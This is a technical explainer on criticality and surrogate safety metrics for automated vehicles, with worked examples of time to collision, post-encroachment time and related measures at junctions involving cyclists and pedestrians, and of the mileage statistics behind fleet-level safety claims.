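# Criticality and scenario metrics for automated driving: vulnerable road users, operational design domains, conflict areas and their validity

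## What are these metrics, and why not simply count crashes?

Criticality metrics are numbers that measure how dangerous a traffic situation is, whether or not anyone crashes. Engineers compute them from the positions, speeds and sometimes sizes of the road users. Traffic engineers have used such metrics since the 1970s, mostly to find dangerous junctions, and call them surrogate safety measures. Developers of automated vehicles and the authorities that approve those vehicles now use them too.

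On a wet evening, a driverless taxi is about to turn right at a junction while a cyclist beside it, on the right, is riding straight on. The taxi's *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that do all the driving. Its *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions its developer built it for (for example, city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in snow). The cyclist is a *vulnerable road user*, someone in traffic without a protective vehicle body. Pedestrians are too, but authors differ about motorcyclists. The *conflict area* is the patch of asphalt, a few metres across, where the paths of the taxi and the cyclist overlap. If the two would collide there unless one of them changed speed or direction, the encounter is a *conflict*. Many authors also count encounters that come close to a collision by some stated measure.

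Now suppose that the taxi brakes and the cyclist passes in front of it with a second to spare. The event will not appear in any crash record, but one can still measure how narrowly the two missed each other at the conflict area and estimate how badly a collision would have hurt the cyclist. The drive also adds a right turn on a wet evening to the developer's coverage of the ODD.

### Why crashes are a slow measure

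Counting crashes is more direct, and it works for common crashes. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of roughly 50 million miles by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That distance is long enough to compare crash rates but far too short to compare death rates.

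The reason is simple arithmetic. Let a vehicle have a chance $r$ of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-r)^n$, which for tiny $r$ is very nearly $e^{-rn}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate lies below $r$, a developer needs a clean run so long that a vehicle with rate $r$ would manage it only one time in twenty. Setting $e^{-rn} = 0.05$ gives $rn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, and therefore

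$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

For a rate of 1 per 100 million miles, that is about 300 million miles without an event. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and calculated 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries require far fewer miles because they are more frequent. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives just under 4 million miles without a reported injury.

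These are lower bounds because they assume a perfect record. One fatal crash raises the 300 million miles to about 474 million. To estimate the death rate itself to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a benchmark, a developer has to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, which is close to the 300 million needed if nobody dies.

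Crash records are also incomplete, which matters most for the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. Johnsson (2020), in *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users*, adds that underreporting depends on how severe the crash was and who was in it, and is a particular problem for pedestrians and cyclists. He also points out that crash counts at one place vary by chance even when the traffic has not changed, and that a method based on crashes has to wait until people get hurt.

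The software also changes before a fleet has driven 300 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses 648 Waymo crash reports from four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, a period that spans three software versions. The paper estimates that the vehicles drove about 116 million miles in that time, or fewer than 40 million per version on average. By the $3/r$ rule, 40 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate.

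A software update probably doesn't invalidate all the earlier evidence, but it is hard to say how much still applies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, treat a new software version, a new city or even a new season as a change that makes past miles uncertain evidence. In their worked example, only the season changes, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous for the car than winter driving was. Under deliberately cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then count as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, likewise limit their statistics to narrow operating conditions, such as dry daytime driving at signalled junctions at 10 to 15 m/s with one software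 version.

### From watching junctions to measuring criticality

Road engineers had too few crashes to study long before anyone automated a car. In *Traffic conflict characteristics*, Perkins and Harris (1967) of General Motors proposed watching intersections for evasive actions instead. They defined more than twenty types of conflict, which observers identified when a driver had to brake or swerve. Simply counting conflicts treats light braking and a desperate swerve alike, so the next step was to grade them. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed a scale based on the time left until two vehicles would collide. In 1978 Allen and colleagues added measures for crossing paths, including post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving the conflict area and the other entering it.

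In Sweden in 1987, Hydén drew this reasoning as a pyramid. Undisturbed passages form the base, followed by potential, slight and serious conflicts, and then crashes, with fatal crashes at the tip. If the pyramid's shape is known and stable, researchers can count serious conflicts over a few days to estimate how many crashes to expect over years.

Much depends on that "if". Johnsson recounts that when Åse Svensson compared sites in 1998, the distribution looked more like a diamond, because the most frequent encounters were not the mildest ones. Its shape also varied with the road design, the type of regulation and the manoeuvre. The connection between conflict counts and crashes is an assumption until someone checks it against crash records.

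In automated driving, the same measures are called criticality metrics, and software now has to compute them, sometimes in real time. The standard survey, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022), defines criticality as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". A criticality metric is a function that takes a traffic situation and returns a number, possibly infinity, for some aspect of that risk. Johnsson divides the severity of an encounter into the risk of a collision and the risk of injury if there is one, and the most common metrics cover only the collision risk.

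Westhofen and colleagues also distinguish scene metrics from scenario metrics. A *scene* is the state of traffic at one moment, and a scene metric can be calculated from that moment alone. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes, and a scenario metric needs the whole sequence. Post-encroachment time is a scenario metric because it cannot be calculated until the second road user has arrived. Summarising any scene metric's values over time turns it into a scenario metric, but the result depends on the summary chosen. Suppose the time to collision in an encounter runs through 5.0, 3.0, 1.8 and 2.6 seconds, and the driver starts to brake at the second reading. Hayward took the minimum, here 1.8 seconds, which shows how close the two road users came to colliding. *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, explains that the Swedish observers took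 the value at the start of the evasive action. That value, here 3.0 seconds, shows how much time was left when somebody reacted. Westhofen and colleagues see no basis yet for calling any one summary the best.

### Time to collision and required deceleration

*Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if they moved as predicted. To put the definition of Westhofen and colleagues in symbols, let $D_t(s)$ be the distance predicted between the two road users $s$ seconds after time $t$. Then

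$$\mathrm{TTC}(t) = \begin{cases} \text{the smallest } s \ge 0 \text{ with } D_t(s) = 0, & \text{if there is one,} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In words: look ahead from time $t$, find the first moment at which the distance reaches zero, and if there is none, write infinity. When one car follows another and both keep their speeds, this shrinks to the gap $d$ divided by the closing speed $v_1 - v_2$:

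$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_1 - v_2} \quad \text{if } v_1 > v_2, \text{ otherwise } \infty.$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is 24 metres behind a van travelling at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h). The car closes the gap at 8 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 24/8 = 3 seconds.

*Required deceleration* answers a different question, namely how hard the car behind has to brake. With constant accelerations, and a follower faster than the vehicle in front, the required acceleration is

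$$a_{\text{req}} = \min\left(a_2 - \frac{(v_1-v_2)^2}{2d},\; 0\right),$$

where $a_2$ is the acceleration of the vehicle in front, negative if it brakes. The required deceleration is the size of this number, which traffic engineers know as the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC). Readers who look the formula up should know that Westhofen and colleagues print a plus sign before the fraction. This must be a slip: with a plus, a car racing towards a van at steady speed would never need to brake. For the car and the van, the fraction is 64/48, so the car needs to brake at 1.33 m/s², which is gentle.

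The two metrics can rank two situations differently. If the closing speed and the gap both double, to 16 m/s and 48 metres, the TTC is still 3 seconds, but the required deceleration doubles to 2.67 m/s². Davis and colleagues relate that the Swedish observers met this problem when they moved from urban junctions to rural ones. They had first used a fixed TTC limit, but found that they had to take speed into account as well.

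Both numbers depend on a *motion model*, the assumption about how the road users will move next. Suppose the van in the first example brakes at 2 m/s². With a constant-velocity model, the TTC stays at 3 seconds because the model leaves out the braking. With a constant-acceleration model, the TTC drops to about 2.3 seconds and the required deceleration rises to 3.33 m/s². A TTC is therefore incomplete without its motion model.

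The choice matters even more at the junction with the taxi and the cyclist. Until the taxi starts to turn, the two travel side by side, and a constant-velocity model extends their paths as parallel lines, so the TTC is infinite even though the taxi is signalling a turn. Crossing paths cause a further problem if the model treats road users as points, because two points will hardly ever reach the same spot at the same instant. Westhofen and colleagues mention two partial remedies: giving the road users their real dimensions, or predicting many possible trajectories for each and searching them for a collision. The second remedy finds dangers that a single prediction misses, but it also flags many harmless encounters.

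### What makes a metric good

Validity and reliability both describe the quality of a metric, but people mix them up in everyday speech. *Validity* is how closely the metric tracks the actual probability and severity of crashes. *Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements agree. A formula always returns the same value for the same data, so for criticality metrics Westhofen and colleagues instead ask whether a slight change in the danger of a scene produces only a slight change in the metric. A metric can be reliable but not valid, like a bathroom scale that is always five kilos off.

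The other two terms apply once somebody has set a threshold that divides critical encounters from uncritical ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly critical encounters that the metric flags, and *specificity* is the share of uncritical encounters that it leaves alone:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}.$$

Here $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and $TN$ and $FN$ are the numbers of encounters that the metric correctly and wrongly does not flag. Suppose 20 of 1,000 encounters are truly critical, and a metric flags 18 of those 20 and 50 of the other 980. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is about 95%, but only 18 of its 68 alarms are correct, because critical encounters are so rare that false alarms easily outnumber true ones.

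All of this assumes that somebody knows which 20 encounters were truly critical, and usually nobody does. The online catalogue *Criticality Metrics for Automated Vehicles*, a companion to the survey by Westhofen and colleagues, grades metrics in words instead. Its entry *Required Longitudinal Acceleration* rates required deceleration high on validity and sensitivity but only medium on specificity, because predicted paths may cross even when one driver is about to turn off. These grades are informed opinions from an expert review of the metrics and don't measure agreement with crash records.

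How much a metric's weaknesses matter depends on its use. Engineers use criticality metrics to filter long recordings for interesting moments, where false alarms waste some time but do little other harm. They also use them to steer simulations towards dangerous test cases, and to decide whether a vehicle has passed a test, which requires a threshold they can defend. A vehicle can monitor its own situation while driving with any metric that doesn't require knowledge of the future, which rules out post-encroachment time. Validity matters most when developers cite metrics in safety arguments, the documents in which they argue that a vehicle is safe enough for the road.

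## How is danger measured where two paths cross?

Time to collision works well when one car follows another. Where two paths cross, it is often infinite, even for road users who miss each other by less than a second.

A cyclist and a car are travelling on paths that cross at right angles. The conflict area is 3 metres long in the cyclist's direction of travel. The bicycle is 1.8 metres long, its front wheel is 10 metres from the area, and it travels at 5 m/s. The car's front bumper is 30 metres from the area, and the car travels at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h). If neither changes speed, the cyclist enters the area after 10/5 = 2 seconds. To clear it, the bicycle has to travel 10 + 3 + 1.8 = 14.8 metres, which takes 14.8/5 = 2.96 seconds. The car enters after 30/8 = 3.75 seconds, 0.79 seconds after the bicycle has left.

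### Why the time to collision is infinite

With a constant-velocity model, the TTC of this encounter is infinite throughout, because the *paths* cross but the *trajectories*, which include timing, don't meet. Westhofen and colleagues trace this point back to 1978.

A small change in the car's starting distance can also make the TTC jump from a finite value to infinity. This example assumes that the two collide whenever both are in the area. If the car had started 23 metres away, it would have entered after 2.88 seconds with the rear wheel still inside, and the TTC would have been 2.88 seconds. From 24 metres, it would have entered after 3 seconds with the rear wheel no longer inside, and the TTC would have been infinite.

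The simple formula for time to collision (TTC), gap divided by closing speed, is a problem at junctions partly because it has only one dimension. Newer versions use two dimensions. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) draws a line from each corner of a vehicle's outline in the direction of its velocity relative to the other vehicle. The length of the shortest line that hits the other vehicle's outline is the distance to collision, and dividing it by the relative speed gives the TTC.

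Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, start from a formula that Guo and colleagues published in 2023. It calculates one time along the road and one across it:

$$\mathrm{TTC}_{2D} = \min(\mathrm{TTC}_{\text{lon}},\ \mathrm{TTC}_{\text{lat}}).$$

Each calculated time counts only if the vehicles would also overlap in the other direction at that moment. The 2023 formula assumes that both vehicles point the same way, which is reasonable in a gentle lane change but not at a junction. Behera and colleagues therefore rotate one vehicle's dimensions and velocity into the other's coordinate system, and they treat a lorry's tractor and trailer as two bodies that can point in different directions. In 30 simulated scenarios with a lorry cutting in, their measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, while the older formula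 identified 7.

The difference extends beyond lorries. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of roadside sensing and safety metrics, cites a finding that one-dimensional values deviate from higher-dimensional ones by roughly 20%, even when the TTC is below 1.5 seconds. However, adding a dimension requires sensors to track each road user's heading and outline continuously.

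The two-dimensional TTC is also infinite for the cyclist and the car, because their outlines never overlap as long as both keep their speed. Grading a near miss requires a different measure, the time between one road user and the other passing through the same place.

### Encroachment time and post-encroachment time

Allen, Shin and Cooper (1978), in *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, proposed several measures built on the conflict area. Write $t^{\text{in}}_i$ for the moment when road user $i$ enters the area and $t^{\text{out}}_i$ for the moment when the last part of it leaves. *Encroachment time* is how long one road user occupies the area:

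$$\mathrm{ET}_i = t^{\text{out}}_i - t^{\text{in}}_i.$$

The cyclist occupies the area for 2.96 − 2 = 0.96 seconds. If the car is 4.5 metres long and the area measures 1 metre along the car's path, the car occupies the area for (4.5 + 1)/8 = 0.69 seconds.

Encroachment time is a weak measure of danger because it involves only one road user. A cyclist on an empty road has the same encroachment time as one who has narrowly avoided a car. The online catalogue *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026) rates the validity, reliability, sensitivity and specificity of encroachment time as low.

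*Post-encroachment time* (PET) involves both. If road user 1 leaves before road user 2 enters,

$$\mathrm{PET} = t^{\text{in}}_2 - t^{\text{out}}_1 \quad \text{for } t^{\text{in}}_2 \ge t^{\text{out}}_1.$$

For the cyclist and the car, PET is 3.75 − 2.96 = 0.79 seconds. It requires no motion model because an observer records both times.

If the car instead brakes at 3 m/s² for the first second and then holds its new speed of 5 m/s, it covers 6.5 metres while braking and the remaining 23.5 metres in 4.7 seconds. It therefore enters the area after 5.7 seconds. PET is now 2.74 seconds, although the encounter began the same way. PET measures how an encounter ended, including anything the road users did to avoid a crash. Nobody can tell from a PET of 2.74 seconds alone whether there was never any danger or whether a driver dealt with it early.

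The problem is plainer if the car starts 20 metres from the area instead of 30 and brakes harder. At a steady 8 m/s it would enter after 2.5 seconds, while the cyclist was still inside. The driver notices late and brakes after 2 seconds at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit on dry asphalt. The car stops 4 metres later, at the edge of the area, 3 seconds after the start. The driver takes 2 seconds to recover, then moves off. PET is about 2.04 seconds, more than twice the value for the earlier car that never braked. Westhofen's catalogue rates the sensitivity of PET as only medium because a vehicle takes time to get going again after hard braking. It rates specificity as high because harmless encounters seldom bring two road users so close in space and time.

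### Predicting the gap

Analysts can remove some of the effect of braking by replacing the car's actual arrival with a predicted one. *Gap time* does this at the moment when the cyclist leaves. If $d_2$ is the car's distance to the area and $v_2$ its speed, then

$$\mathrm{GT} = \frac{d_2(t^{\text{out}}_1)}{v_2(t^{\text{out}}_1)}.$$

A relative of gap time, *initially attempted post-encroachment time*, makes the prediction earlier, when the cyclist enters the area:

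$$\mathrm{IAPT} = t^{\text{in}}_1 + \frac{d_2(t^{\text{in}}_1)}{v_2(t^{\text{in}}_1)} - t^{\text{out}}_1.$$

In the two original versions of the example, both formulas give the same result as PET because the car's speed doesn't change after the first second. The three results differ if the driver brakes late. Suppose the car again starts 30 metres away but brakes at 3 m/s² for one second starting at 2.46 seconds, half a second before the cyclist is clear. The initially attempted version is still 0.79 seconds because the car had not begun to brake when the cyclist entered. Gap time is 1.03 seconds because the car is 6.7 metres away and has slowed to 6.5 m/s when the cyclist is clear. PET is 1.26 seconds because it includes all of the braking.

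Authors don't always distinguish between these terms. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) defines PET in the usual way, but calculates a gap time instead: the vehicle's distance divided by its speed at the moment the pedestrian leaves the vehicle's path. Comparing such values with PETs observed in another study would mix predictions with outcomes.

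*Predictive encroachment time* (PrET) needs nobody to have reached the area yet. At any time $t$, a motion model predicts the positions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the two road users, and

$$\mathrm{PrET}(t) = \min\left(\{\,|t_1 - t_2| : p_1(t+t_1) = p_2(t+t_2),\ t_1, t_2 \ge 0\,\} \cup \{\infty\}\right).$$

The metric is the smallest difference between the two road users' arrival times at any spot that both will pass. If there is no such spot, the value is infinite. This is close to the definition of TTC, but TTC requires both road users to be at the spot at the same time.

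With a constant-velocity model, predictive encroachment time becomes *time advantage*. The formula treats road users as points, so comparing it with PET requires replacing the two arrival times with the cyclist's predicted exit from the area and the car's predicted entry. The time advantage is then 0.79 seconds at the start, whether or not the driver is about to brake. If the driver brakes straight away, it grows to 1.60 seconds after half a second and to 2.74 seconds after one second, where it stays. The series shows the narrow margin at the start and the braking that widened it, whereas PET gives only the last value. This fits *Evaluation of traffic safety, based on micro-level behavioural data* (Laureshyn, Svensson and Hydén, 2010), which describes an encounter as "a process of continuous interplay over time and space".

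A prediction made far from the junction is less certain, since either road user has plenty of time to do something else. The *scaled predictive encroachment time* therefore multiplies the time difference by the sum of the two times:

$$\mathrm{SPrET}(t) = \min\left(\{\,|t_1^2 - t_2^2| : p_1(t+t_1) = p_2(t+t_2),\ t_1, t_2 \ge 0\,\} \cup \{\infty\}\right).$$

If the car keeps its speed, the scaled value is 0.79 × (2.96 + 3.75) = 5.30 at the start. Two seconds later, the time advantage is still 0.79 seconds, but the scaled value has dropped to 0.79 × (0.96 + 1.75) = 2.14. Smaller values mean more danger, so the same time advantage is rated as more dangerous when the two road users are closer to the junction. Westhofen's catalogue gives the unit as seconds, but the product of two times is in seconds squared, so a scaled value should not be compared directly with a PET.

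### Can the driver still stop?

Two simpler metrics describe only the approaching vehicle. *Time to zebra* is the time until it reaches a pedestrian crossing. With a constant speed $v$ and a distance $d$ to the crossing,

$$\mathrm{TTZ} = \frac{d}{v}.$$

If the conflict area were a zebra crossing, the car's time to zebra, the time it needs to reach the crossing, would be 3.75 seconds at the start. When the cyclist enters 2 seconds later, it would be 1.75 seconds if the car has not braked and 3.7 seconds if it has. The value at that moment is the informative one, because time to zebra also falls close to zero when a car nears an empty crossing. The metric also does not cover people who cross beside the stripes.

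*Proportion of stopping distance* relates the distance to the area to the shortest distance in which the vehicle could stop. If $a_{\max}$ is the hardest braking available,

$$\mathrm{PSD} = \frac{d}{v^2/(2a_{\max})}.$$

If the proportion of stopping distance is below 1, the vehicle can't stop before the conflict area. The car travelling at 8 m/s needs 64/16 = 4 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s², so its value at the start, 30 metres away, is 30/4 = 7.5. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², the value halves to 3.75. In the emergency stop described above, which ranked among the milder encounters by PET, the driver began braking with 4 metres left, when the value was exactly 1.

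However, the formula does not include reaction time. A driver who needs one second to react travels 8 metres before braking, so they can stop in time only if they start reacting at least 12 metres from the area, where the metric's value is 3. The metric also leaves out other road users. Its value falls below 1 whenever a car drives through a junction, whether the junction is empty or the car passes just in front of a pedestrian. Westhofen's catalogue accordingly rates the metric's specificity as low.

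### Adding the energy of a collision

With equal PETs, a lorry at 60 km/h and a bicycle at walking pace count as equally dangerous. The *conflict index*, which Alhajyaseen proposed in 2015, combines PET with the energy of the collision that did not happen:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \alpha\,\Delta K\, e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{PET}}.$$

Here $\Delta K$ is the kinetic energy that the two road users would have lost in a collision, calculated from their masses, speeds and directions when road user 1 left the area and road user 2 entered it. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of this energy that reaches the people in the vehicles. The exponential stands for the probability of a collision. Its form is an assumption, and $\beta$ sets how fast the probability falls as PET grows. Analysts have to calibrate $\beta$ for the country, the road layout and the visibility.

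Give the car a mass of 1,500 kg and the cyclist with bicycle 90 kg, and suppose that they would move on as one body after the collision. For two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ meeting at right angles, the lost energy is

$$\Delta K = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,(v_1^2+v_2^2).$$

That is about 3,780 joules if the car is travelling at 8 m/s and 2,120 joules if it has slowed to 5 m/s. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ per second, chosen only for illustration, the conflict index is about 1,715 joules without braking and 137 joules with it. Braking reduces the index by a factor of about 12.5, mostly because the PET is longer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor would be only 4.7, so comparisons between encounters depend heavily on the calibration.

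The energy term also doesn't account for a cyclist's lack of protection. If the cyclist were replaced by a second 1,500 kg car at the same 5 m/s, the lost energy would be almost nine times as large. With the same PET and $\alpha$, the index would rate that encounter as almost nine times as serious, even though cars have crumple zones and the cyclist has none. Westhofen's catalogue lists the index as most suitable for road vehicles.

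### How the conflict area is drawn

The example took a 3-metre conflict area as given. In practice somebody has to draw it, and PET depends on how they do so.

The simplest choice is the point where the two path lines cross. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) finds this point from the recorded tracks of a pedestrian and a vehicle, and takes PET as the difference between the times at which they reach it. If we apply this method to the midpoints of the bicycle and the car, the bicycle reaches the crossing point after 12.4/5 = 2.48 seconds and the car after 32.75/8 = 4.09 seconds. The resulting PET is 1.61 seconds, about twice the 0.79 seconds calculated from the area, because the method leaves out half the bicycle, half the car and half of the area in each direction. At these speeds, the omitted lengths take 0.82 seconds to cover, so a point-based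 PET below 0.82 seconds would mean that the bicycle and the car were in the area at the same time.

Some definitions mix points and areas. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) is a virtual-reality experiment on automated vehicles' external displays for pedestrians. Its text describes PET as the time between the pedestrian leaving a collision area and the vehicle reaching a collision point, but the equation that follows uses the area for both times.

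A conflict area can be defined by drawing a shape around the crossing point. *Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations for Efficient Multi-vehicle Coordination at Intelligent Intersections* (2025) allows a disc or a rectangle, provided that each path enters and leaves it only once. The area can also be a whole lane. For left turns across oncoming traffic, a report from National Academies Press starts timing when the turning vehicle leaves the other vehicle's lane. Merging paths share a stretch of road instead of crossing at one spot. *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, a report by Gettman and Head for the US highway administration, uses conflict lines for merging traffic and conflict points for crossing traffic.

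The conflict area fits more closely if it is drawn from the strips of road that the outlines of the two road users sweep. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and drives through the middle of the 3-metre area, its strip leaves 0.6 metres free on each side. The rear wheel is then clear of the strip after 2.84 seconds, and PET is 0.91 seconds. Extending the 3-metre area by half a metre on the cyclist's exit side instead adds 0.1 seconds to the crossing and cuts PET to 0.69 seconds. For a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, the same half metre would add 0.36 seconds. Where the analyst draws the boundary therefore affects PET most for slow road users.

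Planning software for automated vehicles uses the same geometry in a different form. *Energy- and Time-Efficient Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Planning Using Augmented DAG Search* (2026) describes a conflict by the stretch of each path on which the two vehicles would occupy the same region. On a graph with the cyclist's progress on the horizontal axis and the car's on the vertical axis, this conflict area is a rectangle that spans 10 to 14.8 metres for the cyclist and 30 to 35.5 metres for the car. The encounter is a line on this graph, and it must pass around the rectangle if the two are not to be in the area at once. When the cyclist reaches 14.8 metres, the car is at 23.7 metres, so the line passes 6.3 metres below the rectangle's lower right corner. PET is the time the car takes to cover those 6.3 metres.

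The last option is to divide the road into cells and record when each one is occupied, so nobody has to define the conflict area beforehand. For lane changes on motorways, *hia-gat* (2026) uses cells 5 feet (1.5 metres) long. For every cell the lane-changing vehicle enters, the method finds which vehicle was there last and how long ago, then takes the shortest time gap as PET.

*Enhancing Road Safety Through Multi-Camera Image Segmentation with Post-Encroachment Time Analysis* (Ray Chaudhuri, Jahangiri and Paolini, 2025) used a much finer grid at a junction in Chula Vista, California. The study began with 20 by 20 cells and moved on to 800 by 800, with cells 3.3 centimetres wide. A timer in each cell runs while the cell is empty and resets when a vehicle arrives. The system is less precise in time than in space. It processed 2.68 frames per second, so a car at 8 m/s moves about 3 metres between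 frames. A noise filter also discards gaps shorter than 0.35 seconds, which would include the closest near misses.

Their map shows the *average* gap in each cell, which can hide a near miss. If a cell records one gap of 0.79 seconds and nine of 20 seconds, the average is about 18 seconds. The average also includes gaps between vehicles following one another in the same lane, so a low value may only mean that the lane is busy. The smallest gap between two identified road users is much closer to what PET is supposed to measure.

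### Encounters without a usable PET

PET is undefined if both road users are in the area at once, because the condition in its definition fails. If the car starts 20 metres away and never brakes, it enters at 2.5 seconds, the cyclist would leave at 2.96, and the subtraction gives −0.46 seconds. Some analysts set PET to zero in such cases. The point-based method is more misleading here, because it gives a PET of 0.36 seconds, which looks like an ordinary value even though the two collide.

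A PET of zero doesn't always mean contact. Suppose the car's bumper reaches the 3-metre area at the instant the rear wheel leaves it. The PET is zero, but the wheel is still 0.6 metres from the side of the car's strip. If the area is larger or the paths cross at a shallow angle, two road users can even be inside it together without touching.

A stop inside the conflict area causes a different gap in the data. If the cyclist's chain comes off halfway across and the car stops before reaching the bicycle, the cyclist has no exit time, so PET can't be calculated until the cyclist moves on. If the recording ends first, the encounter has no PET value. Otherwise, PET mostly reflects how soon the driver sets off again.

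A driver may also swerve around the area and never enter it. If the analyst fixed the area in advance, the car has no entry time, so no PET can be calculated. If the analyst draws the area afterwards, around the paths actually taken, there may be a PET, but for a different patch of road from the one where the collision threatened. In either case, filtering a dataset by low PET can miss some of the most dramatic encounters, so finding them also requires a search for hard braking or steering.

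### During the drive or only afterwards

The last column of the table shows when each metric becomes available. For metrics available during the drive, the table gives the values one second after the start, when the braking car has just slowed to 5 m/s.

| Metric | Car keeps 8 m/s | Car brakes to 5 m/s | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity TTC | ∞ | ∞ | During the drive |
| Time advantage | 0.79 s | 2.74 s | During the drive |
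| Scaled predictive encroachment time | 3.72 s² | 18.2 s² | During the drive |
| Time to zebra | 2.75 s | 4.70 s | During the drive |
| Proportion of stopping distance | 5.5 | 15.0 | During the drive |
| Encroachment time of the cyclist | 0.96 s | 0.96 s | Once the cyclist has left |
| Gap time | 0.79 s | 2.74 s | Once the cyclist has left |
| PET | 0.79 s | 2.74 s | Once the car has entered |
| Conflict index ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$ per second) | 1,715 J | 137 J | Once the car has entered |

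Salah and colleagues define gap time as a prediction from current speeds and positions, so they list it among the metrics available throughout an encounter. Under the stricter definition used here, gap time is available too late to protect the cyclist. Salah and colleagues also point out that a traffic signal could use observed PET in live operation by counting the low values in one cycle and adjusting the next.

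To warn the people in an encounter, software has to predict its PET. For *PRISA*, Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026) installed two laser scanners at a junction in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and trained a model on 20 minutes of its traffic. The model predicts the next 2.4 seconds of movement from the previous 1.6 seconds. The system then moves a box for each road user along its predicted path and checks where the boxes intersect. At the end of the 2.4 seconds, the predicted positions were off by 0.93 metres on average, compared with 3.63 metres for a constant-velocity model. A car at 8 m/s covers those distances in about 0.12 and 0.45 seconds, a noticeable part of a PET of 0.79 seconds.

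The short horizon limits how early a warning can come. In the example, the car reaches the area at 3.75 seconds, so its arrival falls within the horizon only after 1.35 seconds. Processing takes another 0.19 seconds, which leaves about 2.2 seconds before the car arrives. That is enough time for an automated brake and probably for an alert driver.

False alarms are the larger problem. In ten minutes at the Chattanooga junction, the system flagged 783 pairs of vehicles for a low predicted post-encroachment time (PET), surely far more than came close to crashing. Bang and colleagues attribute part of this excess to the model's tendency to predict that turning or slowing vehicles will go straight on, into the path of cross traffic. The system also assigns a PET of zero whenever it predicts that neither road user will clear the shared area within 2.4 seconds. Lowering the alarm threshold from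 2.4 to 0.5 seconds therefore removed only 27 of 1,152 alarms.

The printed algorithm may contain a further reason. It lists a shared area only where the two boxes overlap *at the same time step*, which is a predicted collision. As printed, it would return infinity for the cyclist and the car, as TTC does, and almost all its finite values would be zero. The accompanying formula for predicted PET covers road users who pass the same place at different times, so the running software may well differ from the printed algorithm. A reimplementation should compare the areas that the boxes sweep over the whole prediction before subtracting the times.

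## What changes when the other road user is walking or cycling?

A car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long is travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), 25 metres from a zebra crossing. A pedestrian 2 metres from the car's path is walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. If neither changes speed, the pedestrian steps into the car's path after 1.43 seconds. The car arrives after 1.80 seconds, when the pedestrian is half a metre into its path. The time to collision (TTC) is therefore 1.80 seconds.

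A given time-to-collision (TTC) means something different between a car and a pedestrian than between two cars. A pedestrian can stop or turn within about one step, so a prediction based on current speed can become wrong almost immediately. A pedestrian also has no bodywork, belt or airbag, so the harm depends heavily on the car's speed, which neither TTC nor post-encroachment time (PET) measures.

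### Predicting people on foot

Suppose the pedestrian slows from 1.4 to 0.9 m/s. The car now passes just before the pedestrian reaches its path, and the TTC jumps from 1.80 seconds to infinity. If the pedestrian speeds up again a moment later, the TTC can become finite again. The driver can't adjust as easily, because with a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 30 metres to stop.

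Avignone, Bassani and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating unsignalized crosswalk safety in the age of autonomous vehicles*, attribute this jump to a change in the relative velocity. When one road user slows down, the relative velocity changes direction, and the two may no longer be on a collision course. Like Hayward, they use the lowest TTC of the encounter, so an earlier danger still counts if the TTC later jumps to infinity, but a single bad speed reading can then determine the result.

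Constant-velocity predictions cause both false alarms and late ones. Someone who walks briskly up to the kerb and then waits causes a false alarm, while someone who walks along the pavement and suddenly turns into the road causes no alarm until they turn. Westhofen's catalogue accordingly rates TTC as "sub-optimal" for vulnerable road users.

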